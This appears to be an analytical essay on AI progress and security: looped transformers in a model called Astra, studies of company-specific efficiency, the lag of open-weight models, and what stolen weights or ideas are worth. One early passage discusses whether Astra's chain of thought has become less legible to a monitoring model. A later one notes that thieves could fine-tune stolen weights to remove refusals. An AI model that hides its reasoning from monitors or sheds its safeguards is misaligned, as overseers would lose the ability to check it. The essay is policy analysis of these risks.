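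Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, came to a similar view from outside the company, arguing that a better model writes less because it makes fewer mistakes and has less need to go back over its work. He pointed out that Luna, a model from the GPT-5.6 family, used 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody concluded that Sol was less interpretable. According to Sify, he also cautioned that there is no public confirmation that looping is what hides Astra's reasoning.

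The system card gives this explanation some support. OpenAI had a second model read Astra's chain of thought and answer questions about what Astra had done. Astra did worse than Sol mostly because its chains of thought were shorter, and sometimes almost empty. Among longer chains of similar length, much of the gap disappeared, although Astra's reasoning remained less revealing in two of the test settings.

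This doesn't rule out looping as a cause. A model that can do more work between tokens may write less for that reason, but its output would look like that of a more capable model that needed less written reasoning. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have to train a looped and an ordinary model on the same data, bring them to similar ability, and compare how much they write. If it has done this, it hasn't published the results. Pachocki's limit on depth makes a large effect less likely, but OpenAI's researchers also have an obvious interest in the answer.

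### Why an old idea waited so long

flyingpenguin's *OpenAI Astra “Secret Technique” Actually a Decade Old*, a blog post, mocks the idea that recurrent depth was ever a secret. That is fair as far as the idea goes. OpenAI could have learned it from *Universal Transformers*, from Geiping's paper or from Ouro, or had it independently, and no leak or recruit is needed to explain how it knew. The choice between these sources matters little, because all of them were open to every other developer as well.

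For most of those eight years, though, a large developer had little reason to use the idea. Looping didn't save computation, which was usually the main constraint, and a company with enough memory could add more layers instead. The early experiments were also too small to show whether the benefits would last in a larger model. The case for looping became stronger when developers started to care more about reasoning, where it helps most, and when Ouro showed that it still worked in a model trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Astra followed ten months after Ouro. OpenAI may well have started its own experiments earlier, since a company normally tests an architecture on small models before using it in a large one.

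OpenAI's private advantage was probably knowing how to make looping work in a very large model. Zhu and colleagues had reported the main obstacles, including unstable training and the failure of reinforcement learning, but hadn't solved all of them. Astra is a reasoning model, and OpenAI trains those with reinforcement learning, so it must have found a way to combine reinforcement learning with looping. The solution might be as simple as using a fixed number of passes on a larger model, or it might have taken months of engineering.

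Rivals learned none of that recipe from The Information's story, but they did learn that OpenAI had judged looping good enough for its most important product, which they could not have learned from any public paper. That may lead the next developer to adopt looping much sooner, so the eight years before Astra are a poor guide to how quickly the technique will spread after it.

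## How much of a developer's lead comes from private techniques

OpenAI's private recipe for looping gives it a lead only while rivals can't match the results by other means, such as training on more chips. Companies don't publish how much their techniques help, so outsiders have to estimate it from the finished models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the most direct attempt. It compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to see whether some companies consistently got better results than others from the same training compute.

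### The "secret sauce" study

For each model, Mertens and colleagues collected a score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and adjusted it so that pure guessing would score zero. They calculated training compute from the number of weights and tokens. Most of the models came from a public leaderboard that Hugging Face ran until March 2025. They added closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, then fitted this equation:

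ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + period + company + model

Here y is the adjusted score as a fraction and C is the training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which accounts for each further point getting harder to gain as a score approaches 100%. The period term is the same for every model released in the same stretch of nine to 12 months, so it measures progress that the whole field shared. The company term, the "secret sauce", is the same for all of a company's models. The model term is what the other terms don't account for. Ten large developers each have their own company term, measured against a group of small developers.

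These terms can be converted into compute. The estimate of β was 0.789, meaning that ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.789. A term of size e therefore has the same effect as multiplying the compute by

M = 10^(e/β)

The term for the last period was 0.692 higher than the term for the first. Since 10^(0.692/0.789) is about 7.5, a developer in late 2024 needed, on average, about 7.5 times less compute than a developer in early 2023 to get the same score. DeepSeek's company term was 0.282, and 10^(0.282/0.789) is about 2.3, so DeepSeek used its compute about 2.3 times as efficiently as the small developers.

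Differences in compute explained 32% of the variation in scores. Which company built the model explained 14–18%, or as much as 34% when Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models by size. Another 47% was specific to individual models. Among the ten large developers, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, even after allowing for company and release date. Some of that spread must come from errors in the compute figures and from models that specialise in things the test doesn't cover, but it also suggests that companies have trouble repeating their own best work.

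Compute mattered most in the best models. The top score rose from 30.2% for Meta's Llama 2 70B in 2023 to 84.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in early 2025, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. GPT-4.5's estimated compute was about 5,000 (10^3.7) times as large. At 0.789 per tenfold increase, the extra compute added 2.9, more than the whole gain. Shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the two companies added 0.3, while GPT-4.5's inefficiency by OpenAI's own standards subtracted 1.3. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of the best models to compute, and conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead for long without better access to it. Private technique mattered more in small models, where it reduced the compute needed for a modest score about as much as shared progress did.

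### What the company terms measure

The table converts the company terms into compute factors. The 95% ranges are based on the published standard errors but leave out uncertainty in β, so the true ranges are wider.

| Company | Company term | Efficiency relative to small developers | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 62x | 41–92x |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 61x | 37–99x |
| xAI | 0.890 | 13x | 0.2–950x |
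| OpenAI | 0.805 | 10x | 0.2–550x |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 9x | 0.2–390x |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 | 7x | 2–22x |
| Google | 0.627 | 6x | 2–19x |
| Meta | 0.535 | 5x | 1–23x |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 2.3x | 0.6–8x |

OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the most closely guarded techniques in the industry, but the study's estimates of their efficiency are too uncertain to separate them from small developers. They could be anywhere from five times less efficient to hundreds of times more efficient.

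The estimates are precise for Microsoft and Nvidia, but much of what they measure is probably distillation. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on text written by bigger models, and Epoch AI mentions them as an example of how artificial data can save compute. Nvidia made its Minitron models by removing parts of a larger model and training the rest on the larger model's outputs. The compute figures include the training of the smaller model but not of the larger "teacher" model, so the smaller models look extraordinarily efficient. Mertens and colleagues deliberately count datasets and teacher models as part of the secret sauce. But both companies published papers on these methods, and a rival with a good teacher model could have used them.

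A real secret might not show up in the company term. If OpenAI found a technique and its rivals adopted it within a few months, most of the benefit would count as shared progress. If OpenAI found it late in the period and kept it secret, only its newest models would benefit, and much of the gain would end up in the model term. The 14–18% is therefore an estimate of how much lasting differences between companies matter, and the value of secrecy could be much higher or much lower.

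The figure for shared progress is also unreliable. It was no higher in the third period than in the second (0.692 against 0.702), which would imply that the field learned nothing new about efficiency in most of a year. The same calculation gives only 2.2x when limited to the major developers, but 51x when limited to their larger models.

### Doubts about the frontier result

The finding that compute explains nearly everything at the frontier depends on some doubtful compute figures. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is eight times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, a later model. If the true figure were a tenth as large, compute would contribute 2.1 to the gain in log-odds instead of 2.9.

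Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates and still found that compute mattered most. The best model in that version is DeepSeek-V3, which they list at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 19 times Epoch AI's figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴. They probably counted all 671 billion of its weights, although only 37 billion are used for each token. By Epoch AI's figure, DeepSeek-V3 took about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. With β unchanged, that difference explains about 0.5 of the 1.8 gain in log-odds, so most of the improvement would have come from something other than compute. Overstating the compute would also make DeepSeek look much less efficient than it is.

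The result is also weaker when the analysis includes only the larger models of major developers. β falls to 0.467, and compute contributes 1.7 of the 2.5 gain between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. Compute is still the largest contributor, but shared progress adds 0.8 and the difference between the two companies adds 0.7.

The study's main results also leave out ten reasoning models, including o1, because Mertens and colleagues had no data on the compute these models use while answering. When they added the ten back, frontier progress depended less on compute, although compute remained the biggest factor. Reasoning models are the clearest recent example of a technique that one company had before the others, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to them was worth as much as ten times more pretraining compute.

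Even if compute explained nearly all the growth of the frontier over two years, it could explain very little of the gap between two leading companies on a given day. Suppose two companies have the same number of chips, and one has a private technique that gives a 3x gain. The technique adds 0.789 × log₁₀ 3, or about 0.38, to the log-odds, so that company would score 80% where its rival scored 73%. The technique would account for the whole difference, which would be large enough for customers to notice.

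### Techniques that pay off only at scale

A rival that learns a technique may not have enough compute to get much out of it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated how fast techniques had improved between 2012 and 2023. As MIT CSAIL summarised the result, the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months, a gain of about 22,000x over the period. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain by changing one component of small transformers at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the model represents the order of tokens. Most changes gave a gain of less than 2x, and together they gave less than 10x. Published estimates suggest that other innovations added less than another 10x.

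They attribute most of the remainder to two changes whose benefits grow with compute: the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most of any additional compute on a larger model. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that the number of weights and the amount of data should grow at the same rate, a rule named after their model Chinchilla. The Chinchilla rule can be stated in one sentence, but it makes little difference to a small model.

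Some simple algebra shows why a gain can grow. Suppose that a model's error, above some unavoidable minimum, falls in proportion to C^(−a) with the old method and C^(−b) with the new one, where b is larger than a. The compute-efficiency gain is then proportional to

C^(1 − a/b)

which increases with C. According to Epoch AI, the transformer's advantage in these experiments was 6.3x at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Thirty times the compute therefore gave about four times the gain, which implies an exponent of about 0.42. If that trend continued, a company with 1,000 times as much compute as a smaller rival would get about 18 times as large a gain from the same idea.

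Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the transformer accounted for a 352x gain, the better division of compute for 3.7x and everything else they included for 2.6x, for a total of about 3,360x. The researchers measured each share on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply, and the first two changes made up 88% of the total.

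A small developer might not recognise the value of such an idea, because it may look like a minor improvement in a small test. The appendix of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme version of this dependence on compute, in which better algorithms improve capabilities only while there is enough compute to exploit them. Under that assumption, a developer that received all of a leader's algorithms overnight would gain little until it bought more chips. By contrast, ordinary small improvements seem to help all developers by about the same factor.

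These results depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had about 29 million weights, and Epoch AI points out that an earlier version of the paper applied the results up to a scale at least 100,000 times larger than the largest experiment. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had tested for such scale-dependent gains in its own data and found them negligible. Mertens and colleagues found that β rose slightly over time, as it would if techniques increasingly favoured large models, but the rise was not statistically significant.

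Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data. Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of the improvement that people credit to algorithms. If so, the experiments leave out one of the most valuable kinds of private knowledge.

### Can better ideas make up for fewer chips?

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that companies in their position probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage. If both sides adopt the same technique, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold, so a follower needs something that helps it more than it helps the leader.

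Copying the leaders' ideas helps followers catch up only a little, because the leaders also read the followers' papers and hire their researchers. MiniMax and Z.AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they still have to search for a training recipe despite copying. Distillation, however, does favour the follower, because the leader has no better model to learn from. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows the gap several-fold, but not tenfold.

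Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct much of a system from an outline of its design. After DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team spent about seven months building its own version, RoseTTAFold, before DeepMind published the details. On the same set of proteins, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. Epoch AI estimates that the academics used about half as much compute. A capable team that knew only the general design could therefore achieve most of the performance. The unpublished details and DeepMind's additional compute together accounted for the gap of about ten points.

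A large advantage in compute doesn't guarantee a lasting lead. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025 and scored 147.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 the following January with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/86 as much. Moonshot had six more months of published research to draw on and may have distilled other companies' models, and Epoch AI suspects that Grok 4 was inefficient for its size. Grok 4 was also no longer the best model available by then, so the comparison doesn't show that a company with so little compute could take the lead.

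If the leaders managed to keep their techniques private, smaller developers would catch up more slowly. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with modest budgets approach the frontier, accepts this but argues that they would still catch up eventually if the field kept sharing some progress.

### How far behind the followers are

The leading closed developers often match one another within weeks or months. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI matched its score after 23 days with GPT-5.2, Anthropic after 79 days with Claude Opus 4.6, and Meta after 141 days with Muse Spark. The differences between these scores are smaller than their margins of error, so the intervals are rough.

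More people have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better than that day's best open model. The average lag was four months, up from three months in its October 2025 study. It would have been six months if Epoch AI had required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's.

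The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers of open models may train more heavily for the public tests. The longer lag may also be somewhat exaggerated, because those who run private tests often access open models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores.

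On hacking ability, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In May 2026, Amodei said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October, found a similar lag for a newer model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The newest figures are from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counted the days since closed models first reached the same scores.

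| Comparison | Date | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) | Epoch AI |
| Tests with public questions | Mid-2026 | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Tests with private questions | Mid-2026 | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
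| Length of task a model can complete | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Index of hacking ability | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro against earlier closed models | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo against earlier closed models | 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |

A few months can mean a large difference in ability when models improve quickly. In Mozilla's analysis, the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, if open models lag by 4.4 months, closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

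It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divided recent history into three eras and found that open models caught up with the first leading model of each era in about half the time it had taken in the previous one. They took 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap has grown since January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 had made it unusually small. Part of the disagreement comes from the starting point, since Cloutier and colleagues time how long open models take to match one important model, while the other analysis counts many separate scores and gives more weight to private tests.

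### Why a lag in capability is not a lag in ideas

These lags are measured between releases, and developers learn an idea well before they release a model that uses it. Epoch AI points out that a follower that fully understood a new model on the day it came out might still need three months to train its own. The leader has usually had the idea for some time before the release. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. A rival that released an equally good model four months after GPT-4 came out could therefore have finished training it almost a year after OpenAI finished training GPT-4.

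Differences in compute can also cause a lag when everybody has the same ideas. Suppose the leaders' training compute grows fourfold a year and better techniques make each operation three times as effective, both of which are close to published estimates. Their effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. A follower that knows every technique but has a tenth of the compute will be

log 10/log 12 ≈ 0.93 years

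or about 11 months behind. The measured lags of open models are mostly shorter than that. By the same rule, a four-month lag corresponds to a 2.3-fold gap in effective compute and a nine-month lag to a 6.4-fold gap. If the followers really have a tenth of the leaders' compute, they must be using it more efficiently than the leaders do, perhaps with the help of distillation.

The answer changes if techniques improve faster. Epoch AI's best guess is that they improve tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. At tenfold, effective compute grows 40-fold a year, so a nine-month lag corresponds to a 16-fold gap. The followers would then be less efficient than the leaders, which might be partly because they lack the leaders' secrets. Nobody can tell from the lag how much of the lead comes from private techniques without a much better estimate of how quickly techniques improve.

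Anson Ho of Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method behind reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement of o1. Anthropic released its first reasoning model 165 days after o1-preview. If the rumour is true, reproducing the method took at most about two weeks of that delay, and Anthropic spent the other five months turning it into a product or working on other things.

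## What stolen model weights are worth

A rival that obtains another developer's weights already has a product, without the work of turning a technique into one. The weights' value to the rival depends largely on how many chips it has and how soon it could have got an equally good model lawfully.

### Running, adapting and studying a copy

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) argues that someone who has a model's weights needs only its architecture and some computing power to run it. The report cites an estimate that the computing costs less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. At that price, the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The thief would also see the model's full chain of thought, which paying customers often don't, and could use the model without limits or monitoring.

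The thief could fine-tune the model for its own language, products or army. A finished model comes with the habits its developer trained into it, while the pretrained version is a better starting point for a company with its own reinforcement learning software. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from V3-Base for only about $200,000, so a capable thief could skip the expensive pretraining and do the rest itself.

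A stolen model is also an unusually good teacher for distillation. Whoever holds the weights can record the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, and the original developer can't cut off their access by closing an account.

The thief can work out most of the architecture from the file. A reply in the online discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* points out that a weights file at least lists its tables of numbers and their sizes, usually with helpful names. If one table has 150,000 rows and 8,000 columns, the model probably recognises 150,000 tokens and uses an internal state of 8,000 numbers. Sixty similar groups of tables suggest 60 layers, and 256 matching sets within each group suggest 256 experts.

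The sizes of the weight matrices don't show how many experts the router picks for each token, or how many passes a looped model makes through its layers. Ouro-1.4B, which runs 24 layers four times, would look much like an ordinary 24-layer model. But a thief could test guesses, because a model with the wrong settings predicts text badly. Five possible numbers of experts and eight possible numbers of passes make 40 combinations, and a short text is enough to test each one. The thief could therefore discover how many passes a looped model makes, but not how its developer kept training stable.

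### What the file leaves out

Someone who steals the weights doesn't get the training data, the training recipe or the people who will build the next model. Prompting the model can recover some passages it memorised, but not a reliable account of how much of each kind of text its developer used or of the experiments that failed.

Banerjee allows one exception in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a self-described hasty blog post. If the developer trained the model on internal documents, the thief might learn some of the developer's methods by asking the model. A reader replied that the secrets are probably not in the training data of current models. That seems right for the models a company sells, since it has a reason to keep its secrets out of them. But a version trained on the company's own code for its engineers to use could reveal more.

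A stolen model also stays as capable as it was when it was taken, while its developer goes on to train better ones. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, a thief who wanted to match the model released a year later would need a training run about five times as large, and would have to work out the training methods independently.

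### How many copies a thief could run

A thief with 7% as many chips as the victim can run at most about 7% as many copies of the stolen model, provided that its chips are no better and it runs the model no more efficiently. This ratio is the same however many chips each copy needs, because both chip counts are divided by the same number.

The 7% comes from Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which compares the estimated computing capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, with that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 has the capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. If each copy of a model needed 16 H100s, Colossus 2 could run 93,750 copies, and a data centre with 7% of its capacity could run about 6,560. The 7% is approximate, as Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, which would be closer to 5% of Colossus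 2's capacity and enough for about 5,060 copies.

A thief's share of raw computing power probably overstates how much it could do with a stolen model. How fast chips run a model also depends on their memory and on how quickly they exchange data, and the original developer will have designed the model for its own chips. Compressing the weights would let the thief fit in more copies, but the original developer could do the same.

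Epoch AI's projections of Huawei's and Nvidia's output allow a broader comparison of the two countries than one pair of data centres. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of that memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying these gives a total gap in computing power of roughly 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. Chinese companies also use foreign chips, so their disadvantage is smaller than this, but a Chinese thief that depended on Huawei would be short of chips for years.

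The 7% limit matters less if the thief has only one use for the model. A leading developer needs most of its chips to serve customers and train new models. If the developer used 10% of its chips for research agents, a thief that used all of its own chips for them could run 70% as many agents.

### How quickly a copy loses value

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. If the fall is steady, the cost drops by a factor of 13ᵗ after t years, which is about 3.6 (the square root of 13) after six months. A task that cost $1 at the time of the theft would then cost customers about 28 cents, while a thief still running the old model in the old way would still spend $1.

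Roodman and Bye find, though, that prices fall fastest when a capability is new. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of the average rate of decline.

| Assumption | Fall in cost per year | Fall after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Average (Roodman and Bye) | 13x | 3.6x |
| Newly reached capability (Roodman and Bye) | 75x | 8.7x |
| Capability reached two years earlier (Roodman and Bye) | 4.7x | 2.2x |
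| *The Price of Progress* | 5–10x | 2.2–3.2x |

A leading model's best capabilities are new, but the 8.7x figure may overstate the price fall that matters to a thief. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. A thief pays for chips and electricity but not for the developer's profit margin, so the part of the early price fall that comes from shrinking margins doesn't affect it. The thief can also use published methods to run the model more cheaply.

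A thief's position could weaken quickly. If the 3.6-fold fall in prices came entirely from better models that needed less computing for the same work, the victim could do 3.6 times as much of that work on the same chips. A thief that began with 7% of the victim's capacity would then have about 1.9% six months later. Cheaper chips and lower margins explain some of the fall, so the true figure should lie between 1.9% and 7%.

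*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because new leading models are cheaper as well as better. A stolen model offered to the public would also be less of a threat than it seems, for the same reason. Banerjee doubts that a country such as Russia could make money by offering one, because it lacks the chips and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. A thief might sell the weights to another government, perhaps for more than $100 million, but Banerjee thinks the price would be low if that government could download something nearly as good a few months later.

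The advantage lasts roughly until open-weight models catch up, and on most measures they trail the best closed models by four to ten months. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* finds that even models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less, and concludes that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability.

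Stealing a model before its release would give the thief a longer lead. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, so a thief who took it the day training ended would have had it about seven months before any customer, and even longer before an open model caught up.

### LLaMA and Miqu

By 2024, RAND knew of one clear leak of a leading model, Meta's LLaMA, and one debatable leak. Meta began offering LLaMA's weights to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted them on the forum 4chan. Within days, programmers had the smallest version running on a laptop.

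For less than $600, Stanford researchers soon turned the smallest LLaMA into a chatbot that followed instructions fairly well, by fine-tuning it on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. They didn't need the leak, since Meta was giving LLaMA to academics. No company used the weights to overtake OpenAI, which released GPT-4 the same month. Meta doesn't seem to have suffered either. That July it released LLaMA's successor openly and allowed commercial use, and for a while Llama was the most popular family of open models.

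The debatable case was Miqu, a model that an anonymous user posted on Hugging Face in January 2024. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an old Mistral model that a customer's employee had leaked. Testers thought it came close to GPT-4 on some tasks. Less than a month later, Mistral launched a better model and announced a partnership with Microsoft, so the leak evidently did the company little commercial damage.

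Miqu is also an example of what a company can do with another developer's weights. Mensch said that Mistral made the model by training Meta's Llama 2 further. Mistral came close to a competitive product within months without paying to pretrain the base model, although it needed its own data, chips and experienced staff.

Companies have since built many products on open-weight models. In February 2025 Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, fine-tuned DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors. To test how much R1's output could help a weaker model, DeepSeek trained Alibaba's 32-billion-weight Qwen model on about 800,000 examples produced while it was building R1. This brought Qwen's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition to 72.6%, compared with only 47.0% when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the same Qwen model. On this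 test, a team without a strong model of its own would have gained more from access to somebody else's than from knowing the reinforcement learning method.

These leaks probably understate what a thief could gain from a leading model. After a public leak everyone has the weights, so no one gains an edge, whereas a government that stole a model would presumably keep it to itself. Both leaked models were also weaker than GPT-4, and neither could do much research or hacking.

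Open releases, by contrast, may overstate what a thief would gain. Developers publish instructions and software along with the weights, and thousands of users find and fix problems. A thief would have to manage without most of this help, and would have to be careful about selling anything based on the model, because the owner could recognise it. Mensch said the leaked copy of Miqu carried a watermark. Banerjee describes another method, in which the developer trains its model to give a particular response to a secret phrase and then tries the phrase on the suspected copy.

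### Weights or ideas?

RAND argues for protecting weights because they are the product of everything a developer has spent on compute, data and better algorithms, and someone who copies them needs hardly any of those. Its report also focused on weights because they are easier to defend than ideas, since a leading model takes up terabytes while an engineer can memorize its architecture. That focus therefore doesn't imply that ideas are worth less, and two of the report's researchers, Sella Nevo and Henry Alexander Bradley, went on to co-write RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights.

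Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that protecting algorithmic secrets was more urgent than protecting weights. He thought GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the training methods, and that companies were already developing the methods they would use for far more powerful systems. He estimated that stealing these secrets would help China at least as much as having ten times the computing power.

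That figure depends on how far behind Chinese developers would otherwise be. Aschenbrenner assumed that better techniques cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 each year, so a tenfold gain is two years of progress (3.2² ≈ 10). If Chinese developers were only six months behind in technique, the secrets would be worth a gain of about 1.8x. He expected the gap to grow because the leading companies had stopped publishing. It didn't grow for reasoning models, because DeepSeek published its own method four months after OpenAI launched o1-preview, based partly on work it had begun before that launch.

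Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, agrees that secrets are harder to protect. Dean supposes that a thief would need to copy about 2 terabytes a month to steal a leading model's weights, but only a kilobyte to steal some of the most valuable recent insights. (Dean puts the difference at about a million times, but it is closer to two billion.) Even so, the scenario's central theft is of weights. In early 2027 China steals the best model of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, because by then the model can speed up AI research.

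Dean also reports a poll at an AI security workshop in November 2024, in which 21 of 27 people agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading American model's weights before 2030. People who attend such workshops may be more worried than other experts, and the poll did not cover how much the thief would gain.

Sceptics doubt that stealing weights or ideas gives a lasting lead. Tabarrok's and Banerjee's arguments suggest that stolen weights lose their commercial value quickly. On ideas, sceptics can point to Mertens and colleagues' finding that compute matters more than private technique in the best models. Theft may still be worthwhile, because even a few months' advantage can be very valuable to an army or a company raising money.

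Whether weights or ideas are worth more depends on who receives them. A developer that can't afford a large training run gains more from weights, because the victim has already paid for the run. A rival with as many chips as the victim gains more from ideas. It can keep using them in later models, and outsiders would have trouble telling that it hadn't found them itself. The victim's weights would give it only one model, which it would hardly dare to sell.

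### If models do the research

The argument that ideas are worth more than weights depends on a thief still needing a skilled team to build the next model. That need shrinks as models take over research. A model that can choose experiments, write training code and spot a failing run has some of the tacit knowledge that a rival could previously get only by hiring people. The thief could then use the stolen model to look for better techniques and build a successor, and so would still benefit from the theft after open models caught up with the stolen one.

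Dean expresses this as a research multiplier. With a multiplier of 5, a developer using AI makes as much algorithmic progress in one month as it would in five months without AI. DeepCent is the fictional Chinese developer that benefits from the theft.

| Date in the forecast | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| April 2027, after the theft | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
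| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 2.5 |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 5 |

Suppose that both companies would work at the same pace without AI, and that the April multipliers hold for four months. DeepCent then does 16 months' worth of ordinary research, and OpenBrain does 20. At its December multiplier of 1.5, DeepCent would have done only six months' worth. The theft therefore reduces how much further DeepCent falls behind over those four months from 14 months of research to four. But by August, OpenBrain's newer models have made the difference in speed larger than it was before the theft.

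These multipliers are assumptions in a scenario, but the first is now plausible. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, probably mostly because of AI. That is close to the multiplier of 2 that Dean had forecast for December 2026, although METR was comparing Anthropic with its own recent past, when AI was already helping somewhat.

A shortage of chips would limit both how many AI researchers the thief could run and how many of their ideas it could test. A thief with 7% of the victim's chips might have plenty of good suggestions but be unable to test most of them. I therefore expect a stolen research model to be worth most to a developer that already has a lot of computing power and is only slightly behind. The model could be worth more to that developer than any single idea, because it would help find many.

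Banerjee similarly argues that an unreleased model is worth much more to steal if it speeds up research. If a private model made its developer's research five times as fast, a country that stole it could speed up its own research too, and might overtake others in the race.

### Misuse without a lead

A thief can do a lot of harm with stolen weights even without gaining a lead over anyone. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they watch for suspicious accounts and close them, but these safeguards don't restrain someone with a private copy. Banerjee notes that the thief could also fine-tune the model to stop refusing, then use it for mass surveillance or to help develop weapons.

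The limits on competitive value offer little protection against misuse. A criminal group that needs only one copy of a model isn't hindered by the developer's ability to run 90,000. Falling costs make a stolen model less profitable to sell, but they also let more people run powerful models. And a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in its model can change or withdraw its own copies, but not the copies other people have.

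The danger a theft adds depends on what attackers could already download. In July 2026 the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. Stolen weights could therefore give attackers the newest abilities several months early, while software companies were still using the same models to find and fix flaws in their products. Once open models caught up, the stolen copy would add little. The copy would stay useful to attackers for longer if developers of open models began to withhold their most dangerous abilities.

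Stolen ideas can also contribute to misuse. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that leaked insights could sometimes make dangerous capabilities easier to reach. But someone with only the idea still has to train a model, which is beyond most criminals.

The worst case for misuse might be a theft that gives the thief no competitive advantage. Banerjee considers the possibility that activists would steal a leading model and publish it because they believe AI should be open. A government would be less likely to do this, since it would suffer diplomatically if the theft became known. Publication would give the model to every rival and to anyone who wanted to misuse it.

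## What it takes to keep research ideas secret, and what it costs

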